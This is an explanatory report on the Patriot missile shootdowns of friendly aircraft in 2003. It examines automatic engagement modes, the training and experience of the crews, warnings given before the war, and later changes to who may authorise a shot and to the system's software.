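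Bode and Watts wrote their report to support new international law on autonomous weapons, so their conditions are a proposed standard rather than a finding about this crew. If the board was right about reclassification, a delay could have saved the Tornado even without any scrutiny, because the computer could have corrected its own mistake while the crew waited. The board doesn't say how long that would have taken. If the threat had been real, the crew might have lost their radar by waiting.

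### What happens when many missiles arrive together?

Hawley criticizes automatic mode but still thinks Patriot needs a high level of automation against a saturation attack, in which many ballistic missiles arrive at once. He also warns about supervisors who trust the system too little to let it act as freely as such an attack requires.

Suppose ten missiles arrive within 90 seconds and a crew, checking one track at a time, needs 30 seconds for each. It can check three and must either trust the computer on the other seven or let them through. A more skilled crew that needs only ten seconds per track could check nine. Skill can therefore increase the number of missiles a crew can handle without automation, but a large enough salvo will still be more than any crew can check.

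The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks. These would be harder to handle than either Iraq in 2003 or an attack by missiles alone, because crews would have too many targets to examine individually while friendly aircraft flew among them. The task force still recommended more operator control. Hawley agrees with the aim but doubts that people can reliably do a job that consists mainly of watching a computer and stepping in when it fails. He complains that officials have met the requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

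Changing the amount of automation during a battle might reduce the conflict. Hawley and colleagues describe systems in which operators can shift tasks to the computer and take them back as conditions change, and cite an experiment in which this worked better than a fixed division of labour. They regard Patriot's two modes as a limited version of this approach. A crew could approve each shot while missiles arrived one at a time, then switch to automatic mode when a salvo was too large to handle.

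That plan depends on the crew recognising a real salvo. If Riggs's sources are right, the fifteen tracks that Echo Battery's display showed as missiles the day after White's death were friendly aircraft. A crew that had switched to automatic because there were too many tracks to check could have fired at all of them.

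## Were the crews too inexperienced and trained by rote?

Patriot crews need skill to tell a real salvo from a false one, and the two boards of inquiry seem to disagree about how much they had. The RAF board described the crew that shot down the Tornado as "fully trained". The US Army's board wrote that Patriot was "too lethal" for "crews trained to such a limited standard".

Both statements can be true, because the crew could have fully met an Army standard that was too low for the job. The RAF board's criticism supports this explanation. The crew had completed its training, but according to the Ministry of Defence, that training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on identifying false alarms, and so it had left out what the crew needed that night.

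### What a certified crew had to do

In *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, Hawley and Mares (2007) identify the "limited standard" as Table VIII certification, the entry-level qualification for a Patriot crew. A table is a numbered stage of gunnery training. They reproduce one battalion's programme, which had twelve tables in three blocks.

| Block | Deadline after a soldier joins the unit | Who qualifies | Difficulty level of the simulated air battle |
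|---|---|---|---|
| Tables I–IV | 90 days | Individuals | 5 |
| Tables V–VIII | 180 days | A crew together | 11 |
| Tables IX–XII | 270 days | A crew together | 16 |

Table VIII consisted of seven tasks: choosing and occupying a site, packing up the equipment, setting it up again, reloading missiles, running a command post, fighting hostile aircraft and fighting ballistic missiles. Only the last two concerned the air battle. Table XII had the same tasks with a harder battle.

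The battalion's task list does not include spotting a false track or a mislabeled aircraft. Crews did have to process airspace orders, which help them know where friendly aircraft should be, and the simulated battles may have included friendly aircraft. But a crew could apparently pass every table without showing that it could catch a computer error.

Experts the laboratory interviewed often said that Table VIII amounted to a "learners permit". Hawley and Mares describe crews at this level as novices who can cope when "things are as they appear to be", but in both shootdowns things were not as they appeared.

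The programme belonged to the 5th Battalion of the 7th Air Defense Artillery Regiment, and no public source connects it to the units that fired in 2003. Its sample forms carry dates from 1994, so the general structure probably existed well before the war. Hawley and Mares consider that structure excellent but complain that commanders treated the certificate as proof that a crew was ready to fight.

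Some crews may not have met even the limited standard. Unit trainers told the laboratory that soldiers fresh from the Army's school were supposed to have passed Table IV but generally didn't perform at that level, and they said the same of new officers. Hawley and Mares don't say whether the trainers were right. Hawley adds in his Armed Forces Journal article that staff at an advanced training facility often had to give visiting crews extensive remedial training first.

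Units also had a practical reason to certify people quickly. An Army air defence leader quoted in Defense.info's *Visiting the US Army's "Silent Service"* said that a battery needs at least three crews because nobody can watch the display indefinitely. Hawley and Mares accept that a unit may have to certify crews by fixed dates to report its readiness, but they want the training to continue after those dates.

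### Drills and judgement

The Army board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over "high-level judgment". In *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) explain the difference by comparing two parts of a crew's work.

Drills suit the job of packing up a battery because the steps have a fixed order and repetition makes the crew faster and more reliable. An instructor can time the crew, count its errors and tell it which step it got wrong.

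An air battle has no fixed order of tasks. An operator's next step should depend on the clues available, and two good operators may reach the right decision by different routes. Speed is a poor measure of performance because a fast decision may be a bad one. The laboratory found that air defence units nevertheless taught the air battle in much the same way as packing up equipment. Hawley and colleagues write that a trainee could pass every task in sequence and still be "clueless" about how to fight the battle as a whole.

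The way units practised made this worse. After about three runs of the same scenario, trainees recognise it and start acting on what they expect to happen next. Much of the unit training that the team watched was closer to free play, in which crews ran a scenario without an expert beside them to explain why a decision was good or bad. Evaluators then tested the same routines, and crews who passed believed they were ready for combat. Hawley calls this condition "experiosclerosis", a term he takes from the researchers Klein and Pierce.

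Adding false tracks to the training scenarios would have been an obvious remedy, and the Defense Science Board recommended scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". Hawley and colleagues agree but warn that this isn't enough. If crews rehearse the faults of 2003 until they recognise them, handling those faults becomes routine, but the next fault may look different. Crews need enough variety in training to learn that the computer can be wrong in ways they haven't seen.

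Automation also deprives operators of some useful practice. Operators of a manual system build judgement by starting with easy cases and working up to hard ones. Patriot's computer classified the tracks itself, so soldiers had less chance to learn a skill they would need when the computer failed. Hawley concludes in the Armed Forces Journal that poorly trained operators and extensive automation can together produce "a de facto fully automated system". If a crew approves every recommendation, semi-automatic mode works much like automatic mode, but more slowly.

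The US Navy came to similar conclusions after the Vincennes shootdown. According to Hawley and colleagues, more than ten years of Navy research found that operators needed to practise making decisions as a team in ambiguous situations. This gives the criticism of Patriot training some support from outside the air defence branch.

Good judgement can be fast, so even a crew with one minute to act may be able to do more than follow a drill. Hawley and Mares cite research by the psychologist Gary Klein in which experienced people under pressure rarely compare a list of options. They recognise a pattern, think of a response that worked before and quickly imagine whether it will work now. To do this, they must have seen enough cases to recognise the pattern.

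### A missile symbol on an aircraft's path

In an invented example of what a drill can miss, a crew sees the symbol for an anti-radiation missile 16 miles away at 18,000 feet, heading towards its radar. The operator interrogates the track and gets no reply. The track's data show a speed of 480 miles per hour and a descent of 5,000 feet per minute.

At this point, a crew following a drill has done everything correctly by the checklist. It has the symbol, it has interrogated the track, and the rules allow it to fire in self-defence.

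An operator exercising judgement would check whether the object is flying like an anti-radiation missile, as the system has labelled it. At 480 miles per hour, or eight miles a minute, it will reach the battery in two minutes. It is descending at 5,000 feet per minute, so it will pass 8,000 feet overhead. To hit the radar, it would have to descend at 9,000 feet per minute. It is also flying below the speed of sound, which is slower than most anti-radiation missiles.

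Other clues come from outside the display, such as whether anyone has reported an Iraqi aircraft that could have launched a missile, and whether there is a friendly airfield beyond the battery where a jet might be about to land.

None of these clues is conclusive. A missile can fly level and dive late, and the calculation assumes the object will keep its present speed and rate of descent. But together the clues make an aircraft much more likely, and the crew has time to watch for another 20 seconds. If the object levels off or turns, it is probably a jet. If its dive steepens towards the radar, the crew still has about 100 seconds at the present speed, though less if the missile accelerates.

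Nobody in the van would do this arithmetic, but an operator who had watched hundreds of aircraft descend might notice that this one looked like it was landing. Hawley and colleagues call this ability "expertise" and define it as consistently superior performance on the representative tasks of a job. It involves training in procedures, but also deep knowledge of the system and long experience supervised by someone more skilled.

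### How long does it take?

Hawley and colleagues asked experts how long the US Army took to train a newcomer for a Patriot control crew, and compared the answers with the times for two other jobs.

| Job | Time to qualify |
|---|---|
| US Patriot tactical control officer | About 8 months |
| US Patriot tactical control assistant | About 9 months |
| Israeli Patriot tactical control officer | At least 31 months |
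| US en route air traffic controller | 28 to 40 months |

The officer's eight months consisted of about four months of Patriot instruction and as little as four months of learning on the job. The enlisted assistant took a 19-week course, but more than half of it covered maintenance, which left fewer than ten weeks to learn how to fight an air battle.

The comparison with Israel needs care because the Israeli figure includes an officer's earlier service as an enlisted operator and a three-month basic officers' course, while the American figures are closer to a minimum. The stages that Hawley and colleagues list add up to 10 to 18 months for an Israeli enlisted operator to reach the higher grade of control assistant, which is not far from the American nine. The gap is much wider for officers, and it matters because an Israeli crew on alert consisted of three officers, all lieutenants or captains,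 whereas an American crew normally had one officer and two enlisted soldiers.

The Israelis also devoted all of this operator training to the air battle. They tested operators periodically after certification, and anyone who failed came off alert duty automatically.

The laboratory also measures training against a rule of thumb from the psychologist Donald Norman, that entry-level expertise in any complex activity takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or two years of full-time work. At that pace, eight months comes to about 1,700 hours, a third of the total. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours, and Hawley and colleagues concede that the answer depends on how one defines an expert. They cite no study that tested either number on Patriot crews, so the rule can't be used to determine how many months an American crew needed. They also don't claim that the Israelis or the air traffic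 controllers have found the right length of training.

The leader quoted by Defense.info gave a much shorter estimate of four to six months for a well-trained crew. This is close to the 180 days that the battalion in Hawley and Mares's example allowed for Table VIII. The estimate may cover only the time needed to form a crew from soldiers who have finished school. The leader and the laboratory may therefore disagree more about what counts as well trained than about how fast people learn.

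### Who sat at the consoles

According to Hawley's 2007 paper, the air defence branch's traditional way of assigning people tended to put inexperienced soldiers in key posts in the battery and battalion control vans, where a mistake could do the most harm.

Patriot operators also didn't stay in the job long enough to become good at it. Hawley writes in the Armed Forces Journal that they need several years of full-time work just to become journeymen, who are competent but not yet masters. The Army's personnel system made it hard to keep them in one job for that long.

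A comparison with Army helicopter pilots helps explain why. Many of these pilots are warrant officers, specialists who keep flying throughout their careers. Commissioned officers also learn to fly but later become staff officers and commanders. According to the laboratory, Patriot had no equivalent specialist career for the person at the console, so a lieutenant who became skilled at controlling engagements could expect to move on to other work.

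One of the sample forms from the battalion's training programme lists a second lieutenant, the Army's most junior commissioned rank, as the tactical control officer. The lieutenant's crew passed Table VIII just under six months after the lieutenant arrived. The entries are only an example for trainers and are not evidence about any crew in 2003, but the battalion evidently did not think it odd to put a new officer in charge of a crew.

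There is much less evidence about the crews that fired. Hawley's finding is about the branch as a whole, and neither the British summary nor the laboratory's reports give the rank, months in post or training record of anyone on duty during the two shootdowns. Nobody outside the Army can therefore tell whether the soldiers who fired were less experienced than those at Alpha Battery, who checked a similar track on 2 April and did not fire.

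The laboratory began watching Patriot units in 2004, when the Army was fighting in both Iraq and Afghanistan. Hawley attributes part of the turnover to those wars, so some of what his team saw may have been worse than in March 2003. But he attributes much of the turnover to the normal working of the personnel system, which predated the invasion.

Turnover needn't ruin a crew's teamwork. Hawley and Mares cite a study of Army helicopter crews in which coordination training worked as well as keeping the same people together. But they add that this depends on strong individual skills, which they say many Patriot operators lacked.

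Later research suggests why reassigning soldiers early did so much harm. In *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017) found that the Army still trained most air defenders to know the equipment rather than to make decisions. Expert air defenders had often developed their judgement over a whole career. The Army loses more by reassigning soldiers early when their skill comes mainly from years on the job than when a course could teach it to their replacements. The study draws on Hawley's work, but also on its own interviews with trainers, leaders and soldiers.

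### Would a better-trained crew have held fire?

The Tornado shootdown is the stronger evidence that the crews were too inexperienced and trained by rote, because the RAF board thought the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited. Soldiers who had practised with false alarms might have used more of the minute they had, and that could have been enough.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American group that campaigns for missile defence, describes a much harder decision. In its account, the Tornado was descending far more steeply than in a normal landing, and the crew saw a track that would hit their radar within seconds. Even a very good crew might have fired in that situation.

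Public figures allow only a rough check of whether the aircraft seemed to be diving at the radar, because no public source gives the time its descent took. The pilot started down from 23,000 feet, according to the press report in the AI Incident Database, and the missile hit at 17,938 feet, so the aircraft had lost about 5,000 feet. If that took half a minute, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute, which from 16 miles away at an ordinary jet's speed would look roughly like a dive at the radar. If it took a full minute, the aircraft was on course to pass far overhead, like the one in the invented example.

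A steep descent is therefore plausible, but an impact within seconds is less plausible. If the reported distance of 16 miles is right, even a missile flying at three times the speed of sound would have needed about half a minute to cover it. The Alliance also has an interest in defending Patriot. The RAF board's estimate of about a minute is better supported.

Better training would also have had to teach soldiers to wait, and it's hard to see how an instructor could have done that while doctrine called for early engagement. More practice in the existing drills might have made them quicker to fire.

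An expert in that van would still have lacked the wider air picture and would not have known that a group of coalition jets was returning home. Hawley and colleagues themselves doubt that training can solve the whole problem, because even well-prepared operators may not be able to learn reliably when to trust the computer and when to overrule it. A crew that had practiced handling false alarms would probably have had a fair chance of sparing the Tornado, mainly because waiting might have been enough, but the public record does not support a stronger claim.

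For the F/A-18, the answer depends on whose account is right. In Hawley's 2017 version, the tactical director misunderstood the effect of his own order. A five-minute drill could have taught him what readying a launcher does in automatic mode, without years of experience. That counts against the view that the Army relied too much on drills.

But pre-war courses are unlikely to have included such a drill, because by the same account the standby practice began only after the Tornado was lost. An officer who understood how the mode and the launcher status interacted could have predicted the effect of his order without one. The laboratory wanted training to give operators this kind of understanding, which Norman calls a mental model.

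According to Central Command's account, a better-trained crew would have had to doubt its own display and two other stations in the last seconds before an expected impact. Alpha Battery's officers did doubt their own display, but they had more time.

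## Was the danger known before 2003?

Some people in the Pentagon knew before 2003 that a missile symbol on Patriot could be wrong, but crews had little reason to doubt one if nobody had told them. A 1996 Pentagon report recorded that Patriot had often tried to shoot down friendly aircraft in tests, and exercises up to 2002 had similar problems. The evidence for several other warnings is weaker because it comes mainly from John Hawley's recollections decades later.

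| Date | Warning | How the public knows of it |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s to 1984 | Studies argue against automatic mode for fighting aircraft | Hawley's recollection in 2017 |
| 1984 | First guidance is not to use automatic mode | Hawley's recollection in 2017 |
| 1991 | Near misses with friendly aircraft in the Gulf War | Later recollection of anecdotes |
| 1992 | Hawley's unpublished paper on automation | Later recollection, with partial support from a 1994 publication |
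| Early 1990s | Tests show "very high" levels of fratricide | Pentagon report of 1996, quoted after the war |
| 1997, 2000 and 2002 | Patriot targets friendly aircraft in exercises | Military confirmation |
| Before 2003, exact dates unknown | Electronic identification performs poorly in exercises | Official accounts written after the shootdowns |

### Before the Army fielded Patriot

Hawley worked on Patriot development studies from the late 1970s until the Army fielded the system in January 1984. As he remembers it, some people in the Army wanted automatic to be the preferred mode, but the early studies suggested that it was unsuitable against conventional aircraft. The computer's engagement logic was "brittle", meaning it couldn't reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

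Hawley doesn't cite the studies or the guidance against automatic mode. *Optimizing Operator Performance on Advanced Training Simulators* (Hawley, Howard and Martellaro, 1982) describes early work on measuring operators' performance for the Army's research institute at Fort Bliss. It supports his claim that he worked in the field before Patriot entered service, but it covers training simulators, not the choice of engagement mode. The U.S. Army's 1987 manual calls Patriot the first fully automated American air defence weapon, and the same passage lists both engagement modes without recommending either.

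Even if Hawley's memory is accurate, the studies didn't quite cover the situation in 2003. They dealt with using automatic mode against aircraft, before Patriot could hit ballistic missiles. A commander in Iraq who used automatic mode against missiles could reasonably have thought the old advice no longer applied. But the general point about brittle software still applied, because a jet that looks like a missile is an ambiguous case.

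### The Gulf War and the tests that followed

Hawley mentions several reports of near misses in 1991, when Patriots in automatic mode misclassified or misidentified friendly aircraft, but he calls the reports anecdotal and gives no dates or units. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), published the day before Nathan White's death, also mentions incidents in the 1991 war involving friendly electronic warfare aircraft. It is a poor source, because it attributes the Tornado's loss to Patriot ignoring a friendly IFF signal, whereas the RAF board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had sent one. The US Department of Defense's account of Patriots firing at phantom targets in 1991 is better evidence of errors in that war, though they did not involve friendly aircraft.

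CBS News quotes a 1996 Pentagon report as finding "very high 'fratricide' levels" in tests in the early 1990s. This is the strongest evidence that the danger was known, because officials wrote it down seven years before the invasion. The quotation doesn't include a rate, however, and a high rate would be less alarming in a deliberately difficult test than in a routine one.

Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's tests of Patriot from 1994 to 2001, told CBS News that the tests used real aircraft and soldiers operating the system, and that friendly planes would have been shot down if the missiles had been real. The military later confirmed that Patriots firing simulated missiles had friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in the March 2000 exercise.

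A crew in an exercise might fire at a friendly aircraft because its transponder didn't respond, because the crew took it for an enemy aircraft, or because the software classified it as a missile. The public accounts of these exercises don't separate the three causes, and only the third closely matches what happened in 2003. The evidence that testers had seen this misclassification comes from Hawley, who writes that a series of operational tests had revealed it but doesn't name the tests.

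Electronic identification was also known to perform poorly in exercises, as the Defense Science Board and the Army briefing reported by Government Executive acknowledged. Both accounts date from after the first shootdown, but they are fairly credible because officials had little to gain by admitting that the problem was old.

A lawsuit over White's death went further. According to the Arizona Daily Star, it alleged that the misidentification of friendly aircraft was frequent and "well-known to Raytheon", the manufacturer, before he died. This is one side's allegation, and it adds little to the test results.

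### Did Hawley predict the shootdowns?

By 1992, Hawley was convinced that the Army was heading for trouble by using Patriot in automatic mode, and that year he wrote his paper on automated command and control. He recalls urging caution in several conversations with system and training developers, without success. After the 2003 war, a specialist from the Army's inquiry told him that the paper had predicted everything.

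The 1992 draft isn't public, so outsiders can't check that verdict. Hawley identifies it as the first version of a paper he and colleagues published in 2005 under the same title. The published version doesn't mention an earlier draft, but its bibliography supports his account. Of its 40 references, 27 date from 1992 or earlier, as one would expect of an updated older paper. The works it cites for "automation misuse" and "automation bias", two ideas central to the laboratory's explanation of the shootdowns, date from 1996 and 1997. The draft can't have drawn on that research, though it may have discussed excessive trust in other terms.

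A better check is Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, which he published nine years before the war. It covers work from October 1992 to September 1993, and several of its warnings fit what reviewers found later:

- People who supervise a machine lose track of the situation, so they are slow to notice a problem and slow to decide what to do.
- Their skills decay because they rarely use them.
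- The armed forces trained people for automated systems in much the same way as for manual ones.
- Most of the rules in Patriot's software were invisible to its operators.

Hawley also cited research showing how easily operators forget which mode an automated system is in. The tactical director later described making almost exactly this mistake on 2 April. But the research concerned systems that offer operators many levels of automation, and Hawley used it to question whether such systems would help, not to warn about Patriot's launchers.

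Other parts of the note weaken the claim that Hawley had predicted everything. He didn't mention friendly fire, misclassification or excessive trust in the computer, and he didn't advise against automatic mode. He most sharply criticized semi-automatic mode, in which operators had to make keyboard entries and operate switches, tasks he thought the machine could handle better. He thought this gave decision makers the false impression that people had a meaningful role.

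He also proposed research on expert systems, a more capable form of automation in which software applies stored rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Operators would choose how much to hand over to it. He suggested that this help might let less-trained people perform satisfactorily, as long as more skilled controllers at higher headquarters made the harder decisions. After 2003 he put much more weight on the need for expert crews.

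The note therefore shows that Hawley understood the general kind of failure well before the war, but not that he foresaw Patriot misclassifying friendly jets as missiles and shooting them down. The unpublished paper may have been more specific, since the note's main purpose was to describe a research programme.

The dates he gave in 2017 are also a little unreliable. He recalled that the project ended in late 1992, but the note, which appears to describe the same project, records another year of work. The team was building a simulator for experiments on how soldiers work with automation. It finished a first prototype in January 1993, but the contract ended for lack of funds before the experiments could begin.

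### What twenty years of assessments missed

In the mid-1980s the Army set up MANPRINT, a programme for considering people and training when developing equipment. Hawley's 2007 review of MANPRINT's work on Patriot covered the available assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s into the 1990s.

The early assessments mostly checked controls, displays and symbols against a military design standard. Assessors also relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews with experienced users. These methods can reveal a badly placed switch or a confusing symbol, but they are less useful for judging whether a crew can supervise an automated battle. Users who don't understand a new function can't report what they haven't noticed.

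The assessments stayed the same over those years even though Patriot changed a great deal. Hawley found no discussion in them of whether crews were losing the ability to supervise the system effectively, or of their need for greater expertise. The assessors also never mentioned well-known failures elsewhere, such as the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the Vincennes shootdown, although specialists had discussed both widely.

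Many of the human-performance problems that became obvious in 2003 had begun to appear in earlier tests. The usual response was to dismiss them as isolated training issues that the Army's schools or units could fix later. According to Hawley, most were never addressed.

Calling a problem a training issue moved it out of the process that forces repairs. Under the rules Hawley describes, a programme manager whose equipment fails a test must produce a "get well" plan before the Army releases the equipment, and an independent evaluator monitors progress. But the evaluator can only report a training problem to the commands in charge of training, which don't have to produce a plan. Hawley observed this after a test in 2006, so applying it to the 1990s is an inference, though it would explain why the earlier problems disappeared from view.

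MANPRINT made this worse by dividing its work into separate fields, such as equipment design, staffing and training, and doing little to connect them. The most serious problem involved more than one field, because automating the equipment changed what operators needed to learn. Specialists could properly assess the console and the training course separately without noticing that the new console had made the old course inadequate.

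Hawley's review is limited as evidence because he doesn't list the documents or quote from them, and he can't tell whether the assessors missed the larger problems or saw them and left them out. But he is criticizing his own field, which makes his criticism more believable than if he had blamed only the Army's commanders or Raytheon.

### Why the warnings changed so little

The Army's confidence in Patriot after the 1991 war made the warnings easy to ignore. Hawley writes that the Army then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. Near misses may even have made the system look safer than it was. Hawley himself had been confident in the war's new weapons, writing in 1994 that they had "incredible accuracy and lethality".

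The critics also had no ready alternative. Hawley accepted in 1994 that modern air battles moved too fast for people to manage without computers. He thought operators needed continuous, meaningful involvement in the process, but admitted that researchers didn't know how to provide it without losing some of the benefits of automation.

The Army also relied on operators to catch the computer's mistakes, although, according to Hawley, nobody had tested whether they could. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* states, "The operator can override any automatic engagement decision." The controls do allow this, but an operator also has to recognise in time that the decision is wrong.

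The system's safety depended on how often crews caught the software's errors. If the software classified 100 friendly aircraft as missiles and crews caught 99% of the errors, one aircraft would be in danger. If they caught 90%, ten would be. Improving the software wouldn't show the Army which rate was more accurate, but testing crews in a simulator before the war could have.

The exercises had already given some reason to doubt the assumption that crews would catch Patriot's errors. Coyle's tests had soldiers at the controls, and Patriot still engaged friendly aircraft in simulation. Unless the crews had orders to let the computer act alone, they had failed to stop at least some mistaken engagements. These results should have prompted a study of how often crews caught errors, which the tests had not measured.

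### How much of this is hindsight?

The relevant warnings are easy to pick out in hindsight. Before the war, they were mixed in with many other test results and complaints, some of which probably predicted failures that never happened. No public list exists of the warnings that proved wrong, so it is hard to judge how much attention a reasonable official would have paid to the relevant ones.

Chance also affects how good a warning looks. Suppose the system was dangerous enough in 2003 to cause an average of two shootdowns in a war of that size. If shootdowns were independent, there would still have been about a one-in-seven chance of none. Hawley's concerns would then have looked exaggerated, even though the system would have been just as dangerous.

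Hawley claims that specialists in his field are good at predicting the kinds of errors people will make with automation but poor at predicting when or how often. The record supports him. Tests had shown that Patriot could engage friendly aircraft, and human-factors research had shown that supervisors often intervene too late. But no one predicted in any public document from before the war that a Tornado coming in to land would look like an anti-radiation missile, or that an order to ready the launchers would cause Patriot to fire at a track.

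Criticising the decision to stay in automatic mode after the Tornado's loss takes much less hindsight. Joseph Cirincione, who had directed a congressional assessment of Patriot, went further, telling the Los Angeles Times that the Army should have stood the system down until it knew why Patriot was shooting down planes. That would have left troops without their main defence against ballistic missiles, whereas switching to semi-automatic mode would have kept that defence in place.

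## What did the Army change in the system and in who may order a shot?

Some Patriot units put their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost. After Nathan White's death eleven days later, the Air Force withdrew the units' authority to fire at anything, even in self-defence, according to Hawley.

The Air Force made that decision during the war, more than a year before the Defense Science Board or the Army Research Laboratory made any recommendations. Changes to the equipment came more slowly. The Army added a control that makes Patriot wait for consent, wrote new software, tried out a different command post and planned for a successor system that never entered service.

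### Permission from the Air Force

Under the new rule, a battery whose display showed a missile could fire only if the Air Force's controlling authority specifically approved the shot. This removed the standing permission under which a crew had shot down the Tornado. The rule might also have saved White, because an Air Force controller could have checked which coalition aircraft were over Karbala. The battalion's stations were mostly confirming one another's mistake.

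Hawley considers the rule impractical against ballistic missiles, because a crew often wouldn't have time to ask permission. He thinks it took Patriot out of the fight. The effect was never tested, because there were no more ballistic missiles to shoot at and no Patriot battery fired again during the invasion.

He doesn't give an exact date for the decision. Riggs's sources said Echo Battery was free to fire on its own authority on 3 April, the day after White's death. Either the new rule took more than a day to reach that battery, or one of the accounts is wrong.

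Hawley said in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force kept authority over every Patriot shot. Published doctrine is more flexible. Under *JP 3-01*, the US armed forces' joint manual on air and missile threats, the commander of the whole joint force initially holds the authority to engage and typically delegates it to an area air defence commander, who may also run the air campaign. In a region without active fighting, the authority may stay at that level. When fighting is imminent or under way, the joint commander can let regional or sector commanders authorise shots.

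U.S. Air Force doctrine favours delegating air defence authority to the lowest practical level that the rules of engagement and the defence plan allow. Under the U.S. Army (2020) air defence manual, Army officers command their units, but control of the units' fire is subject to the joint commander's directives and any authority delegated from above. Doctrine would therefore allow a commander to repeat the ban of April 2003 or to give batteries much more freedom.

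According to Aviation Week's *U.S. Army’s Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026), the 32nd Army Air and Missile Defense Command shot down more than 1,200 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones over 14 months in the war with Iran. Approving each shot individually would have been hard during a large attack, so crews probably had standing permission to fire at some kinds of target. But the article doesn't describe the rules of engagement, and the total includes targets shot down by systems other than Patriot.

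Authority to fire Patriot missiles therefore still comes from above the battery. It is unclear from public sources whether a crew today can fire in self-defence without asking permission, and the rules may differ between regions.

### Weapon Safe

The standby workaround tied preparing a launcher to releasing it to fire. The Army replaced it with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley described in Armed Forces Journal in 2011.

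Under Weapon Safe, the computer still works out whether a track meets the criteria for an engagement, but then waits for an operator's explicit consent before engaging it. If the operator is confused, distracted or away from the console, the system does not fire.

In Hawley's account of the 2 April shootdown, this would have made the order "Bring your launchers to ready" do what the tactical director intended. The launchers would have gone to ready, and he would still have had to decide whether to fire. He might have approved the shot anyway, because several stations appeared to be tracking the same missile, but he wouldn't have fired by accident.

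Weapon Safe offers much less protection against a wrong label, because it requires someone to decide to fire but gives that person no new information about the track. The British account suggests that the crew chose to fire at the Tornado, and a crew that believed the anti-radiation missile symbol would have consented just as readily under Weapon Safe.

In his article, Hawley doesn't say when the Army introduced Weapon Safe or how it differs from semi-automatic mode, in which an operator also approves each engagement. The difference is probably that Weapon Safe keeps the faster automatic process running up to the last step. Hawley calls the control "a step back from fully automated engagement operations", which is a fair description as long as crews leave it on.

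### Is automatic mode still in use?

Patriot still has an automatic mode, but past fratricides led the Army to stop using it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). This part of the paper draws on the defence publisher Janes and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance rather than on an Army order, and it doesn't say when the Army stopped.

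The claim is hard to reconcile with Hawley's view that ballistic missiles require more automation than semi-automatic mode provides. Engineers may have improved semi-automatic mode since 2003, or the Army may no longer describe a battery as automatic when Weapon Safe is on. In the Congressional Research Service's description of semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies and identifies tracks, sends the IFF query and recommends an action before a person makes the "go/no go decision". A battery under Weapon Safe could fit that description too.

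In either case, the default has changed since 2003. A Patriot crew that does nothing should now see no launch.

### What PDB-6 was for

A spokesman for Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, told SpaceNews in 2005 that the Defense Science Board's report had confirmed that Patriot performed as designed. That claim is compatible with the board's criticism, because a design that let the software label a friendly jet a missile would itself need to change.

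The Army tried to change the system mainly through Post-Deployment Build 6 (PDB-6), a software release for Patriot units already in service. According to Hawley, the Army developed it to address many of the deficiencies that had surfaced in Iraq and that people generally thought had contributed to the shootdowns. He mentions "wide-ranging software fixes" but doesn't list them.

DefenceTalk's *Full Range and Capability of Affordable Patriot Weapons System Demonstrated* describes PDB-6 as a mixture of changes users had requested, performance improvements already planned, and lessons from Iraq, so friendly fire was not the only reason for it. An engineer could fairly call PDB-6 a success because it intercepted missiles better, even if it did little to protect aircraft.

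The most important unanswered question is whether PDB-6 tightened the criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile. The British board found the criteria far too broad, but no public description of PDB-6 mentions them. The Army may have good reason to keep them secret, since an enemy who knew the criteria could design a missile to evade them. But without that information, outsiders can't tell whether today's software would classify a Tornado on the same descent as a missile.

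The Army tested the PDB-6 software with soldiers from the summer of 2006 into early 2007. Officials then asked for a conditional release, which would let units receive the software before every problem was fixed. Hawley complained that the request mostly ignored the human performance problems the test had revealed. Later releases included PDB-7 and PDB-8.

### The Fire Coordination Center

The laboratory's first recommendation, in October 2004, was to re-examine Patriot's automation, the operators' roles and the chain of command, so that soldiers rather than the computer made the final decision to fire. Hawley wrote in Armed Forces Journal that the laboratory's team later concluded that the main fault lay in how all the people and stations worked together, more than in any one piece of equipment.

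The Army used the PDB-6 test to try out the Fire Coordination Center, a new part of the battalion's command post. Hawley compares it to the combat information centre on a Navy Aegis cruiser, the room where officers combine reports from radars and other sources and direct the ship's fighting. In 2003, the crews in the battery's control van and the battalion's control station decided whether to fire. If the new centre worked well, it would take over as the unit's "trigger-puller".

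Hawley took this as an implicit admission that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle. The battery's radar would still track the target and its launchers would still fire, but a larger staff with more outside information would decide whether the target was hostile. According to Hawley, the Army had to show that the centre gave its staff enough extra awareness to make better decisions, and that the staff could make those decisions in time.

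The USS Vincennes, a Navy Aegis cruiser, had a combat information centre, but its crew still shot down an airliner in 1988. A bigger staff can catch one person's error, but its members can also persuade one another that the error is correct, as the stations on 2 April seem to have done.

The Fire Coordination Center also depends on communications. If it had been in charge, the isolated battery that shot down the Tornado would have needed a rule for what to do when it lost contact. A rule against firing would have left the battery exposed to a real missile, while letting it decide for itself would have returned the decision to the crew in the van.

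It isn't clear what became of the centre. Hawley listed it in 2007 among changes still to come, but didn't mention it four years later when he described the follow-on work in Armed Forces Journal. The Congressional Research Service still says that the operators in the control van decide whether to engage. If the centre did enter service, it doesn't appear to have permanently taken that decision away from them.

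Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had modified Patriot's chain of command and control to increase oversight of engagement decisions. He thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system isn't always right.

### From Mode 4 to Mode 5

The Defense Science Board wanted the armed forces to "find and fix" the problem with Mode 4. A replacement, the newer encrypted Mode 5, was already in development, and the Naval Air Warfare Center briefed the task force on it in February 2004.

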